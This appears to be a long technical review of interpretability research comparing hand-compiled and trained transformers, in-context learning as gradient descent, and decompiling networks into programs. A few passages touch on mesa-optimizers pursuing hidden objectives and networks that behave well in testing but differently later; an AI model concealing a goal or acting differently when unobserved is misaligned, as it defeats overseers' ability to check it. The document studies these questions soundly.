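|---|---|---|
| Brackets, three times the length | 98.5% | 88.6% |
| Brackets, nearly balanced | 96.6% | 75.3% |
| Addition with cascading carries | 47.8% | 49.1% |
| Addition of four-digit numbers | 0.9% | 6.6% |
| Counting, three times the length | 2.8% | 3.5% |

The model seems to have learned something close to the program for brackets. It did not do so for addition and counting, even though it had learned to store the program's variables and depended on them. Some tests went beyond what the compiled programs could handle, so not every failure counts against the method. Still, Vergara-Browne and Soto accept that a fully injected algorithm should work on all kinds of input, which theirs did not.

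This result means that researchers might find the right variables inside a trained model, show that disturbing them spoils the answer, and still be wrong to conclude that the model follows the algorithm those variables suggest.

### The clock and the pizza

In modular addition, numbers wrap around, so 9 + 5 is 2 on a 12-hour clock. Zhong and colleagues reported in 2023 that similar networks trained on this task could learn either of two algorithms, which they called the clock and the pizza. Researchers then disagreed about whether the two were really different.

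Both start by placing the numbers on a circle. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) gives the point for a number a as

(cos(2πfa/n), sin(2πfa/n)),

where n is the size of the clock and f, the frequency, is how many times the numbers wrap around the circle. A trained network uses several frequencies, each with its own circuit.

The clock method adds the two angles. With n = 12 and f = 1, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The total is 420°, which is the same as 60°, the angle for 2. A network has to multiply to do this, because

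cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

The pizza method only adds the two points as vectors. For 9 and 5, the result is at 210°, halfway between them. For 1 and 1, which also add up to 2, it is at 30°, in the opposite direction. The later layers must therefore treat opposite directions as the same answer. The vector's length also depends on how far apart the two numbers are. For 9 and 3 the points cancel out, so the network has to rely on another frequency, such as f = 2, where 9 and 3 are at the same point.

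The distance between the two numbers affects the length of the pizza's vector but not the clock's, so researchers can test for the difference by checking whether a network's output depends on that distance. *67 Parameters. Perfect Addition* describes a step in MicroAdder similar to the pizza's first step, in which the network averages two points on a circle. MicroAdder uses only part of the circle, so it never has to average opposite points, which would cancel out.

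*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks share one algorithm at a more abstract level, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. Under this theorem, certain sets of remainders identify a number. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5.

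Each group of units in the networks narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and several groups together narrow it to one number. In a pizza network with n = 59, one group had a frequency of 15. Because 59/15 is about 3.9, a unit in this group that responds strongly to some number also responds to the numbers four above and four below. The study found the same pattern in a clock network.

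Both accounts can be correct. Researchers can use the shared description to understand how the network will combine several partial answers. To predict the effect of editing the first layer, they also need to know whether the network uses the clock or the pizza algorithm, because the vectors in that layer behave differently in each.

### Testing whether two networks share a mechanism

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to tell whether two networks use the same algorithm without first identifying the algorithm. They create variants of each network by changing components outside the circuit for the task, which should leave the algorithm intact. If the two networks share an algorithm, a variant of the first should be no more similar to the first network than to the second.

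Their score, called congruity, is based on two comparisons per round, one starting from each network. If s is the number of times that a variant was closer to its own family, and n is the number of rounds, then

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

In 100 rounds there are 200 comparisons. The score is 1 if variants are closer to their own family in 100 of them, as expected by chance, 0.5 if they are closer in 150, and 0 if they are closer in all 200.

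Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. They hand-coded six transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They then made 100 semi-synthetic variants of each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs that combined a sorting and a counting algorithm averaged 0.01, so the score also reflected how closely related the algorithms were.

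Sun and Toneva then tested language models on indirect object identification. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models used one circuit for this task and Pythia models another. Average congruity was 0.73 among the GPT-2 models, 0.92 among the Pythia models, and 0.13 between the two families. If the method is reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one. Sun and Toneva suggest this for the Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters. But they could not explain some exceptions, such as a raised score between the smaller Pythia model and GPT-2 Medium.

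The method requires knowing the circuit well enough to change only what lies outside it, and circuit-finding methods are often wrong. It also measures whether a linear map can turn one network's activations into the other's and back, so a difference in encoding could look like a difference in algorithm. In the compressed sorting network, for example, a linear map can turn (0, 0, 1) into 2, but no linear map can turn 0, 1 and 2 back into (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

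Sun and Toneva's experiments do not compare a hand-coded network with one that learned the same task through ordinary training. The AdderBoard entries would suit that comparison because they include many networks of both kinds, and the networks are small enough to check the result by hand.

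## Hand-built networks that learn from examples in their input

Researchers have directly compared hand-coded and trained weights on one task, learning a rule from examples in the input. In the simplest case, the two match almost exactly.

Large language models can learn from examples in a prompt, which is called in-context learning. Given "hot, cold; tall, short; fast," they continue with "slow". The weights stay the same, so anything the model picks up from the examples must be in its activations. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) suggested that attention layers can do this learning by gradient descent, adjusting a much smaller model that exists only in the activations. They showed this was possible by writing the weights of such a layer by hand.

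### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

Suppose the input contains N examples, each pairing a vector xᵢ with a target yᵢ, and a query x whose target is missing. The small model is linear, y = Wx, and starts at W₀. Its loss is

L(W) = (1/2N) × sum of ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖²,

and one step of gradient descent with step size η changes W by

ΔW = −(η/N) × sum of (W₀xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢᵀ.

The prediction for the query therefore changes by

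ΔW x = −(η/N) × sum of (W₀xᵢ − yᵢ)(xᵢ · x).

This looks a lot like attention. The dot product xᵢ · x scores how relevant each example is to the query, and W₀xᵢ − yᵢ is the information that comes from that example. Ordinary attention would also put the scores through a softmax, so von Oswald and colleagues left the softmax out. If each token e contains both x and y, their linear attention layer computes

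new eⱼ = eⱼ + P × sum over i of (W_V eᵢ)(W_K eᵢ · W_Q eⱼ).

They set the matrices as follows, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged:

```
W_K = W_Q = [ I   0 ]     W_V = [ 0    0 ]     P = (η/N) I
            [ 0   0 ]           [ W₀  -I ]
```

W_K and W_Q keep x and discard y. W_V calculates the starting model's error on each example, and P scales the result by the step size.

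In this example, the points are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the step size is 0.2 and the starting weight is 0. The query is x = 3, so its token is (3, 0).

| Example | Error of the starting model | Score with the query | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | −2 | 3 | −6 |
| (2, 4) | −4 | 6 | −24 |

The products add up to −30, and multiplying by η/N = 0.1 gives −3. The query token becomes (3, −3), and flipping the sign of its second entry gives a prediction of 3.

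The layer subtracts ΔW xⱼ from every target yⱼ. It also subtracts ΔW x from the query's empty slot, which starts at −W₀x and ends at −(W₀ + ΔW)x. Because this leaves the result negated, the network's final projection can multiply it by −1 to correct the sign.

Ordinary gradient descent gives the same answer. When the weight is 0, the slope of the loss is (−2 × 1 − 4 × 2)/2 = −5, so one step raises the weight to 0.2 × 5 = 1, and the prediction at x = 3 is 3. This is half the correct answer of 6, since the points follow y = 2x.

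The layer also changes the example tokens, to (1, 1) and (2, 2). Their second numbers are now the errors that remain after the first step. A second layer with the same weights can therefore take another step, which raises the prediction to 4.5, and a third raises it to 5.25. (The query never counts as an example.)

Two extensions bring the construction closer to a real transformer. With an MLP before the attention layer, the small model can be linear in the MLP's outputs, which lets the network learn nonlinear functions. When each x and y are separate tokens, an earlier attention layer can copy the pair into one token. The same kind of copying is the first half of an induction head, a circuit researchers have found in language models.

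Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, worked out different constructions for the same problem. One takes a gradient step on a single example, using several layers that copy, multiply and add. Another computes ridge regression, which fits a line while penalising large weights. For the two points above, ridge regression gives

w = (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) / (1² + 2² + λ) = 10 / (5 + λ),

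where λ is the strength of the penalty. With no penalty this is ordinary least squares, and it gives the correct weight of 2 without any repeated steps. With many inputs, the division becomes a matrix inversion, which the construction builds up one example at a time.

### What small trained networks learn

Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a single linear attention layer from scratch. Each training problem had a new random linear rule and ten examples of it, each with ten input numbers. On 10,000 fresh problems, the trained layer's predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step with the best step size.

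The researchers also compared the trained weights with the hand-built ones. After correcting for one arbitrary scaling factor, they found a match close enough to see by eye. Averaging the two sets of weights gave a layer that worked just as well as either. On inputs larger than any in training, the trained layer and gradient descent both got much worse, by the same amount.

The hand-coded and trained weights match about as closely as anyone could hope, but a single layer without softmax or an MLP has few other ways to solve the problem.

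Deeper trained networks did better than the construction predicts. Networks with two layers sharing the same weights beat two steps of plain gradient descent, and networks with five separate layers beat five steps. Von Oswald and colleagues matched their behaviour with a variant they call GD++, which also transforms the inputs at every step to make the loss easier to descend. Simple averaging of weights no longer worked for the five-layer networks, and adding softmax and layer normalisation worsened the match with gradient descent.

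Akyürek and colleagues trained larger, standard transformers on similar problems, and gradient descent was a poor description of most of them. The best approximation depended on the number of layers:

| Layers | Closest match |
|---|---|
| 1 | One step of gradient descent, though not a close match |
| 2–4 | Ridge regression |
| 8 or more | Ordinary least squares |

When the examples contained random noise, the networks' predictions followed ridge regression with the penalty that statistical theory recommends for that amount of noise.

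These comparisons cover only outputs, and gradient descent started from zero and run for long enough also reaches the least-squares answer. Akyürek and colleagues therefore trained small probe networks to read intermediate quantities from the activations. The probes could recover the sum of each x times its y from around layer 7, and the fitted weights from around layer 12. Both constructions compute the two quantities in that order.

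However, the probes had to be nonlinear, whereas the constructions store these numbers in plain form. The ridge construction for 16 inputs also needs on the order of 16² = 256 numbers per token, while trained networks came close to ridge regression with 32. The trained networks had probably learned to compute something similar in a different way.

### Proofs about the best possible weights

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved that for one linear attention layer, the weights with the lowest possible loss perform one step of preconditioned gradient descent. "Preconditioned" means that the step size differs between directions. If λᵢ is the variance of the inputs in direction i, the best step size in that direction is

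1 / [ (n + 1)/n × λᵢ + (sum of all the variances)/n ],

where n is the number of examples. With ten examples and two directions whose variances are 1 and 4, the step sizes are 1/1.6 = 0.625 and 1/4.9 = 0.204. Smaller steps in the high-variance direction prevent overshooting. The second term makes the steps more cautious when there are few examples. If all directions have the same variance, this is plain gradient descent, as in the hand-coded layer.

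The proof assumes that:

- attention has no softmax;
- the inputs and the true rule come from normal distributions, with no noise in the targets;
- the query does not count as an example;
- the loss is an average over all possible problems, not a finite training set.

Showing that training reaches the lowest loss takes a separate proof, which Ahn and colleagues credit to Zhang, Frei and Bartlett's *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023), again for a single layer. For deeper networks, Ahn and colleagues could mostly prove only that certain weights that implement algorithms like gradient descent are critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero. Training could stop at such a point, but other weights might give a lower loss. One of these points corresponds to GD++.

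### Training to predict the next item

In all these experiments, researchers trained the networks on the same kind of problem they later tested them on, whereas language models learn to predict the next token of ordinary text.

Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained networks to predict the next item in sequences where each item is a fixed matrix times the previous one. Each sequence has its own matrix, so the network has to work it out from the items so far. A single linear attention layer again learned to perform one step of gradient descent almost exactly.

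The evidence is less direct for standard transformers with seven layers, softmax and MLPs. The first layer learned to join neighbouring items, as the theory predicted. As sequences got longer, the network's prediction error fell in nearly the same way as that of a hand-designed algorithm run for seven steps. The researchers had tuned the algorithm's settings for accuracy, not to imitate the network. Probes also predicted the next item more accurately from deeper layers. On sequences with enough dimensions, replacing the softmax in any one layer after the first made little difference. These results fit gradual optimisation, but other algorithms that improve their answer from layer to layer might produce similar ones.

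In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically when this kind of training produces a network that performs gradient descent. They studied one linear attention layer and simple sequences in which the matrix changes the direction of each component but not its size. If the first item of each sequence comes from a suitable distribution, such as a normal distribution centred on zero, and the weights start out in a convenient form, training converges to a layer that performs one step of gradient descent.

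Zheng and colleagues proved that the trained layer will not perform plain gradient descent if every sequence starts from the same vector of ones. Their simulations suggest that it instead learns something like preconditioned gradient descent.

Even where the layer learns gradient descent, its answers can be poor. With normally distributed starting values, the prediction averages one fifth of the correct next value, however long the sequence. For each component, the layer multiplies the correct value by sx², where x is the component's size in that sequence and s is the learned step size. The ideal s would be 1/x², but the weights have to use the same s for every sequence. When the starting values have a variance of 1, training settles on

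s = (average of x⁴) / (average of x⁶) = 3/15 = 1/5.

Since x² averages 1, 5sx² also averages 1, and the prediction is on average a fifth of what it should be. Large values dominate the average error and make the step size smaller. The layer has learned the algorithm in the construction, but one step of it isn't enough for the task.

### The case against extending this to language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) object to treating these results as an explanation of in-context learning in language models in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* They distinguish the claim that a transformer can be given weights that make it learn by gradient descent from the claim that models trained on natural text do so for any well-defined task. The constructions prove the first claim, but this gives little support to the second.

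That seems right, although the second claim is also stronger than what von Oswald and colleagues proposed. They suggested that language models use similar mechanisms, but expected their results to explain only "a limited part of a complex process".

Shen and colleagues calculated how many zeros the construction would need in a model the size of Meta's LLaMA-7B. With 4,096 numbers each for x and y, the key matrix has 8,192 × 8,192 entries, and only 4,096 of them are nonzero, so more than 99.99% must be zero. They counted the entries close to zero in LLaMA-7B's actual matrices and found far fewer.

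This rules out a literal copy of the construction, but not the same computation in another form. Only the products W_KᵀW_Q and PW_V affect the output, so even the small trained layers did not need to match the construction's individual matrices. Rotating the residual stream, as researchers can do with a Tracr network, would make the products dense too. A language model would presumably also use the same weights for much else. A better test would be to look for properties that rotation doesn't change, or to intervene on the supposed examples and errors and check whether the answer changes as it would under gradient descent.

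Shen and colleagues also point out that P contains the number of examples, so it would have to change with the prompt. This is less of a problem in a real transformer, because softmax attention takes an average, which already divides by the number of tokens.

The early experiments trained networks on in-context regression, which language models are never trained to do. The work on next-item prediction partly addresses this objection, since it shows that gradient descent can emerge without training specifically for in-context learning. The trained networks could even do regression from examples afterwards, though not optimally. But every training sequence still followed a single hidden rule throughout, and ordinary text is much messier. Zheng and colleagues also showed that a change as small as the choice of starting vector can lead to a different algorithm.

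**Order of examples.** Gradient descent on a batch of examples gives the same result in any order, but a language model's output depends on the order of the examples in its input. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight examples of news topic classification in ten different orders. Its output probabilities varied considerably, and more than those of models fine-tuned with order-dependent versions of gradient descent.

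This is good evidence against one exact batch step in LLaMA-7B, but stacked layers can be sensitive to order even if each uses the von Oswald construction. In a language model, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first layer uses less information to correct early examples than later ones. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 2), a query at x = 3 and the same settings as before, one layer predicts 1.8 in either order. Two layers predict 2.82 in the order given and 2.94 if the examples are swapped. Von Oswald and colleagues recognised in their second paper that stacking the layers in this setting no longer gives ordinary gradient descent. Nobody seems to have tested whether this effect is large enough to explain LLaMA-7B's behaviour.

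Shen and colleagues compared in-context learning with fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on the same examples. The two methods produced clearly different output probabilities, and fine-tuning was less accurate. On the news task, the fine-tuned model got 42% right with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 69%.

The construction, though, adjusts a small linear model on top of features that the network already has, rather than fine-tuning a whole language model. Shen and colleagues tried to allow for this by fine-tuning only one layer's value matrix, and the gap remained. But they acknowledge that they could not search every part of the model that might serve as the small linear model.

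The objections refute the claim that language models in general learn from examples by plain gradient descent, but some heads in some models may still do something like it on some tasks. Shen and colleagues themselves call the equivalence an open hypothesis.

### Context as a change to the weights

*Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) restores softmax attention to the theory and proposes that transformers may learn to classify examples by a kernel version of gradient descent, which compares inputs using a more flexible measure of similarity than the dot product. Von Oswald and colleagues built the learning into the architecture by designing a layer that solves the least-squares problem exactly. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, cites a 2025 successor called MesaNet. These designs may be useful, but they are not evidence about what a standard transformer learns.

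The broadest claim comes from Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*. They proved that the effect of a prompt on a transformer block is always equivalent to a change in the weights of its MLP. Let W be the MLP's first weight matrix, a the attention output for the query without the examples, and δ the amount by which the examples change that output. Then the smallest suitable change is

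ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖².

Suppose W is the single number 2 and the examples raise the attention output from 3 to 4. The MLP then receives 2 × 4 = 8. The formula gives ΔW = 2 × 1 × 3/9 = 2/3. Without the examples, the altered weight also gives (2 + 2/3) × 3 = 8.

This change is another way of describing the same output and does not take place in the computer. The description holds for any prompt and any weights, including a network's random weights before training, so it cannot be evidence that a particular model has learned to learn.

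Dherin and colleagues also show that as the prompt gets longer, the implied weight changes take the form of gradient descent. They concede that this is a matter of algebra, because any series of additions can be written as steps down some suitably chosen loss. The result is more informative when that loss is related to the task. For linear attention with the right weights, the loss is the squared error on the examples, and the theory reproduces von Oswald and colleagues' single step. In a small transformer they trained on regression, the implied changes also pointed in nearly the same direction as those from fine-tuning, but they did not show this for a language model.

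ΔW also depends on the query, so the examples do not produce one updated model that could answer every question. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) wrote a single fixed update based on this theory into Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. On six tasks, including giving antonyms, naming capitals and doubling numbers, the updated model got about 13% right with no examples in the prompt, compared with 89% for the original model with 16 examples.

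Skianis and Likas also asked frontier models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, to edit the small model's weights so that it could do the tasks without examples. They did not mention theories of in-context learning. In 89 of the 138 runs they examined, the main strategy was to measure how the examples shift the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, and write that shift, called a task vector, into the weights. Opus 5.5's edits averaged 90% accuracy in the runs that finished.

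Task vectors suggest a simpler account of in-context learning, in which the examples mainly determine which of its existing abilities the model uses. Sixteen pairs of antonyms cannot teach a model the antonyms of other words, so it must have learned them already. But this account is also incomplete, because when Skianis and Likas wrote task vectors into the weights with a simple script, the model did well on antonyms and capitals but got almost no doubling problems right. All six tasks were also familiar, so the model had little new to learn. A rule the model could not have seen in training would be a fairer test of whether it can fit a rule from examples.

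Their results also complicate Shen and colleagues' comparison of outputs. Fine-tuning on the same 16 examples reached 87–88% accuracy with most methods, and the fine-tuned models gave the same answer as in-context learning on 81–83% of test items. Poor fine-tuning settings may therefore explain part of the gap that Shen and colleagues found, though the models and tasks were different. But much of the agreement came from items that both methods got right. When in-context learning got an item wrong, the fine-tuned models made the same mistake only 13–18% of the time.

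### Why researchers call these networks mesa-optimizers

In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained model that itself runs an optimisation process. They were concerned that such a model might pursue a different objective from the one used to train it.

Von Oswald and colleagues adopted the term "mesa-optimizer" because their networks have two levels of optimisation. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its prediction error over many problems. Each time the trained network runs, its layers adjust an implicit linear model to reduce the error on the examples in that input. In their second paper, they say they chose the term to stress that the inner process is learned in training, not built into the architecture. By that definition, the hand-coded layer is not a mesa-optimizer, even though a trained layer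 with the same weights is.

The process fits the word's definition, but the word can suggest much more than the experiments found. The inner objective is the squared error on a few examples. The process adjusts only a set of numbers used to make predictions, and these disappear once the input has been processed. It doesn't choose actions, plan ahead or compare possible futures. A single layer doesn't even search, since it applies one fixed formula once. The networks have no goal of the kind that matters for worries about deceptive or power-seeking AI, and they offer no evidence on whether a language model could have a hidden goal.

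These results show that training a network only to predict can produce an optimisation procedure inside it. In the simplest cases, researchers can also read the inner objective from the weights, which nobody can do for a frontier model.

The second von Oswald study contains a harmless example of an inner objective that suits training but not a new task. In the training sequences, every item depends on the one before, so the networks learned to treat each neighbouring pair as an example. When the networks were then given regression problems in the form x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, they correctly paired x₁ with y₁, but they also paired y₁ with x₂, which are unrelated. With n real examples, this adds n − 1 false ones. The error initially rose as the networks saw more examples, then stayed higher than necessary.

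## Extracting programs from trained networks

Von Oswald and colleagues knew what to look for in their trained layers because they had already written a candidate by hand. Researchers usually don't have such a good guess, so some have tried to reverse what Tracr does and recover a readable program from a network's weights.

### Decoders for compiled weights

Tracr can generate as many pairs of programs and weights as needed, so one approach is to train a second network on these pairs to translate weights back into RASP. A programmer could also write an exact inverse of the compiler, but it would only work on Tracr's own output. In *Inverse Tracr*, Baker (2023) trained a decoder instead, hoping it would work on messier weights.

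The decoder had 774 million parameters and learned from about 900,000 random programs. Baker then tried two harder kinds of network. For one, Baker compressed the residual streams of compiled networks, as Lindner and colleagues had done. The other kind was semi-synthetic. Baker trained all the weights from a random start, but rewarded each network for matching a compiled network's output at every layer. The results on new programs were:

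| Networks | Code tokens right | Programs at least 70% right | Whole programs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled | 73% | 58% | 0.4% |
| Compressed | 66% | 38% | 0.3% |
| Semi-synthetic | 60% | 8% | 0.0% |

A decoder can get many tokens right just by learning which lines of code are common, so the last two columns are more informative. The training sets also shrank, from 900,000 compiled programs to 150,000 compressed ones and 71,000 semi-synthetic ones, which may explain some of the decline.

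Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, did much better on compiled weights. Their decoder reproduced 26% of 1,000 new programs exactly, and 73% of its programs behaved the same as the original. For example, one original took the absolute value of a count, while the decoder's version replaced negative numbers with zero, which makes no difference because counts are never negative. Matching behaviour is easier than it sounds, though, because about 60% of a sample of their random programs gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs.

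Neither decoder has recovered a program from an ordinarily trained network. Thurnherr and Riesen left trained weights, which look very different from Tracr's, to future work. Their decoder was also about 1,000 times larger than the networks it decoded. A more basic problem is that to train a decoder for ordinary networks, researchers would need many ordinary networks whose programs they already knew, and they don't have them. Baker's semi-synthetic networks are the closest substitute, and the decoder never got a whole program right on them.

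### Rewriting a network as a program

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no examples. It uses algebra to rewrite a trained transformer as a very long program, then deletes as much of the program as possible. The program is in D-RASP, a dialect of RASP in which `select` produces a score instead of a yes or no, and `aggregate` uses an ordinary softmax.

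The rewriting relies on the fact that the residual stream starts out as a sum of two parts, one for the token and one for its position. Let t and p be lists of zeros with a single 1 marking the token and the position, and let E and P be the matrices that convert them into the stream. An attention head's score between positions i and j is then

(E tᵢ + P pᵢ)ᵀ QᵀK (E tⱼ + P pⱼ),

where Q and K are the head's query and key matrices. Multiplying this out gives four terms. The one that involves only tokens is

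tᵢᵀ (EᵀQᵀKE) tⱼ.

The matrix in brackets has one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry in row "a" and column "b" is the amount added to an "a" token's attention score for a "b" token. People can read this table, but they can't interpret Q and K on their own. The table's size also doesn't depend on the residual stream's width.

Later layers work the same way but have more variables. In a network with four heads per layer, each head makes a new version of every existing variable, so attention multiplies the number of variables by five. Huang and colleagues then try to split the MLP into a separate function for each variable, which doubles the number again. The two original variables therefore become 20 after one layer, 200 after two and 2,000 after three. Each head in the fourth layer needs a line for every pair of these, so the four heads need 4 × 2,000², or 16 million,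 lines. The whole program has 16,201,616 lines.

Layer normalisation doesn't fit this scheme, because its scaling factor changes from position to position:

(x − mean) / √(variance + ε) × γ + β.

Huang and colleagues assume that a constant can replace the division, which leaves

(x − mean) × γ′ + β.

This is linear, so they can absorb it into the neighbouring matrices. They prove that if the assumption holds exactly, some D-RASP program has the same outputs as the network. In practice, they train γ′ to keep the predictions close and check how much they change.

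The assumption may be a serious obstacle for language models, where Sah found that the scaling factor varies widely. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning can make language models satisfy the assumption with little loss of performance, but the resulting program would describe the fine-tuned model rather than the original.

### Deleting and simplifying

The next step is causal pruning. Huang and colleagues attach an adjustable gate to each part of the program and train the gates to keep the program's predictions close to the original network's while closing as many gates as possible. A constant replaces whatever a closed gate removes. Pruning starts with large groups of lines, which avoids writing out all 16 million.

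They count a network as decompiled if the program's output matches the network's on at least 90% of inputs. For tasks with several output tokens, an input counts as a match only if every token is the same.

Finally, they try to replace the remaining matrices with simple ones from a library, such as "the key equals the query" or "the key is one position before the query". They do the same for MLPs, with functions such as "keep only the largest entry". If nothing in the library fits, someone has to work out what the operation does from its inputs and outputs.

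For the task of finding the most frequent letter in a string, the 16,201,616 lines shrink to three:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(a1)
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

Bakalova (2026) explains this program in a blog post with the same title as the paper. The selector in the first line is empty, so attention is equal everywhere and a1 holds each letter's share of the input. For the input b, a, b, c, the shares are 1/4 for a, 1/2 for b and 1/4 for c. The second line uses these shares as scores for the possible answers. The third turns the scores into probabilities, and the answer is b because it has the largest share.

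The original network had four layers with four heads each, nearly all of which were unnecessary for this task. The program extracted from a one-layer network trained on the same task started at 56 lines and was simplified to an equivalent three-line program.

### Comparing the programs with Tracr's

Some of the extracted programs resemble what a person would write, and others solve the problem differently. Tracr's sorting program counts how many numbers are smaller than each one. The trained sorting network writes its answer one number at a time, and at each step its attention favours the smallest number larger than the one it has just written. Given 10, 15, 4, 9, it writes 4, 9, 10 and then 15. No number is larger than 15, so its attention then spreads out, and an MLP converts that into a signal to stop. Tracr's network outputs the whole list at once, so the difference between the programs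 may come from the output format.

A network trained on nested brackets rediscovered part of Tracr's method for counting. It has to say which symbols may come next when brackets can be at most four deep. Attention gives it only the proportions of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers, and there is always exactly one start marker. The program allows another opening bracket only if

share of opening − share of closing < 4 × share of start markers.

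After the start marker and four opening brackets, the shares are 4/5 for opening brackets, 0 for closing brackets and 1/5 for the start marker. The two sides are equal, so a fifth opening bracket is not allowed. The start marker serves as a known unit, as it does in Tracr, but here the network learned this method through gradient descent without anyone specifying it.

### Which networks could be decompiled

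Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For each task they kept the network that did best on the longer inputs. Whether it stayed accurate there (length generalization) was a good guide to whether the method worked:

| Type of task | Generalised | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
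| Algorithmic | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Every network failed to generalise on three of the algorithmic tasks: parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated symbols. The "formal languages" are sets of strings defined by simple rules, such as having an even number of a's.

All five failures among the networks that generalised involved layer normalisation. The method failed on one network that handled brackets up to three deep with 100% accuracy at every length, but succeeded for depths of two, four and twelve. It would be odd if only the depth-three network lacked a simple algorithm, so a failed decompilation is weak evidence that a network has none.

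When Huang and colleagues retrained the algorithmic networks from ten random starts per task, they also decompiled at least three that missed their cutoff for generalising, which was 90% accuracy on the longest inputs. So the link between generalising and being decompilable is strong in these experiments, but not perfect.

Part of the link may also come from how Huang and colleagues tested it. A program has to match the network on inputs of up to 150 tokens, so if the network fails on long inputs, the program has to reproduce its mistakes, which is much harder than reproducing correct answers. To check this, they took six networks that were nearly perfect up to length 50 but poor on the longest inputs, and required programs to match them only up to length 50. Three of the six became decompilable. Decompilation still failed completely for the other three, so their computation seems to be complicated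 even where they give the right answers.

### What this means for models that use heuristics

Huang and colleagues regard the failures as a finding about transformers rather than a fault in the method. In their view, a network that relies on rules of thumb has no short program to extract. That is reasonable, but it makes the method least useful where people most want it. If a network has learned a clean general algorithm, its good behaviour on familiar inputs is a fairly good guide to its behaviour on others. The risky networks, which behave well in testing and then do something else, are mostly the ones the method could not decompile.

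Under the 90% threshold, a program can disagree with the network on one input in ten and still count as a success. That is accurate enough for learning roughly how a network sorts numbers, but not for ruling out rare behaviour.

They doubt that anyone could express a whole language model as a simple RASP program, because the model's training data is so varied. They think it more plausible that a language model contains small programs for particular tasks. Their program for copying strings without repeated tokens supports this, because it is an induction head, which language models also have. To find what comes after a 14, it looks for the earlier position that follows a 14 and copies the token there. Nobody has yet shown that the method can extract such a program from a language model. The method would also need adapting, since it assumes GPT-2's way of encoding positions and most current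 models use others.

### ARC's stricter standard

The four-layer network for the most frequent letter has about three million weights in its layers, judging by its dimensions. Yet the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, says it can't fully understand a network with only 432 weights.

In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* released a set of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The difference comes mainly from what ARC counts as an explanation. The three-line program is never wrong if it is read as "choose the most common letter", but the four-layer network got 0.3% of the longest inputs wrong. ARC would want an explanation to account for those errors, and the program doesn't.

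For ARC, explaining a network means estimating how well it performs by reasoning from its weights, without running it on examples. A very crude estimate for a network that chooses among ten options would be 10% accuracy. ARC judges better estimates in two ways.

The practical test is whether the estimate is at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computing. Sampling is hard to beat for ordinary accuracy but poor at finding rare failures. If a model does something dangerous once in a billion inputs, a million samples will probably miss it. ARC hopes that reasoning from the weights could still give a good estimate.

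The other test, surprise accounting, measures how many coincidences an explanation assumes. Checking that a weight is positive when it could equally have been negative adds one bit to the total. If the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network, ARC considers the network fully understood.

### A network with ten parameters

The networks that ARC has studied most are trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. With two numbers, that means finding the position of the smaller one. The network for the two-number case has ten parameters. It reads the numbers one at a time and updates two internal values, u and v.

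ARC's analysis led to a hand-built version that is always right. For each new number x, it computes

new u = ReLU(x − u + v)

new v = ReLU(−x + u − v),

with both starting at zero. At the end, the score for the first position is u − v and the score for the second is v − u. For the input 3, 5:

| After reading | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 |

The scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly chooses the first position.

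The trained network works in much the same way but with less tidy weights, and it is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. To explain this, ARC divided the possible inputs into six regions, in each of which the network is linear. In four of them, the signs and relative sizes of the coefficients guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the network in effect compares a₀x₀ with a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ differ by about one part in 2,048. It therefore makes mistakes only when the two numbers are almost equal. For normally distributed inputs, this happens with a probability of about

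1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1/13,000,

which is very close to the measured error rate. Getting a similarly precise answer from samples would take tens of thousands of them.

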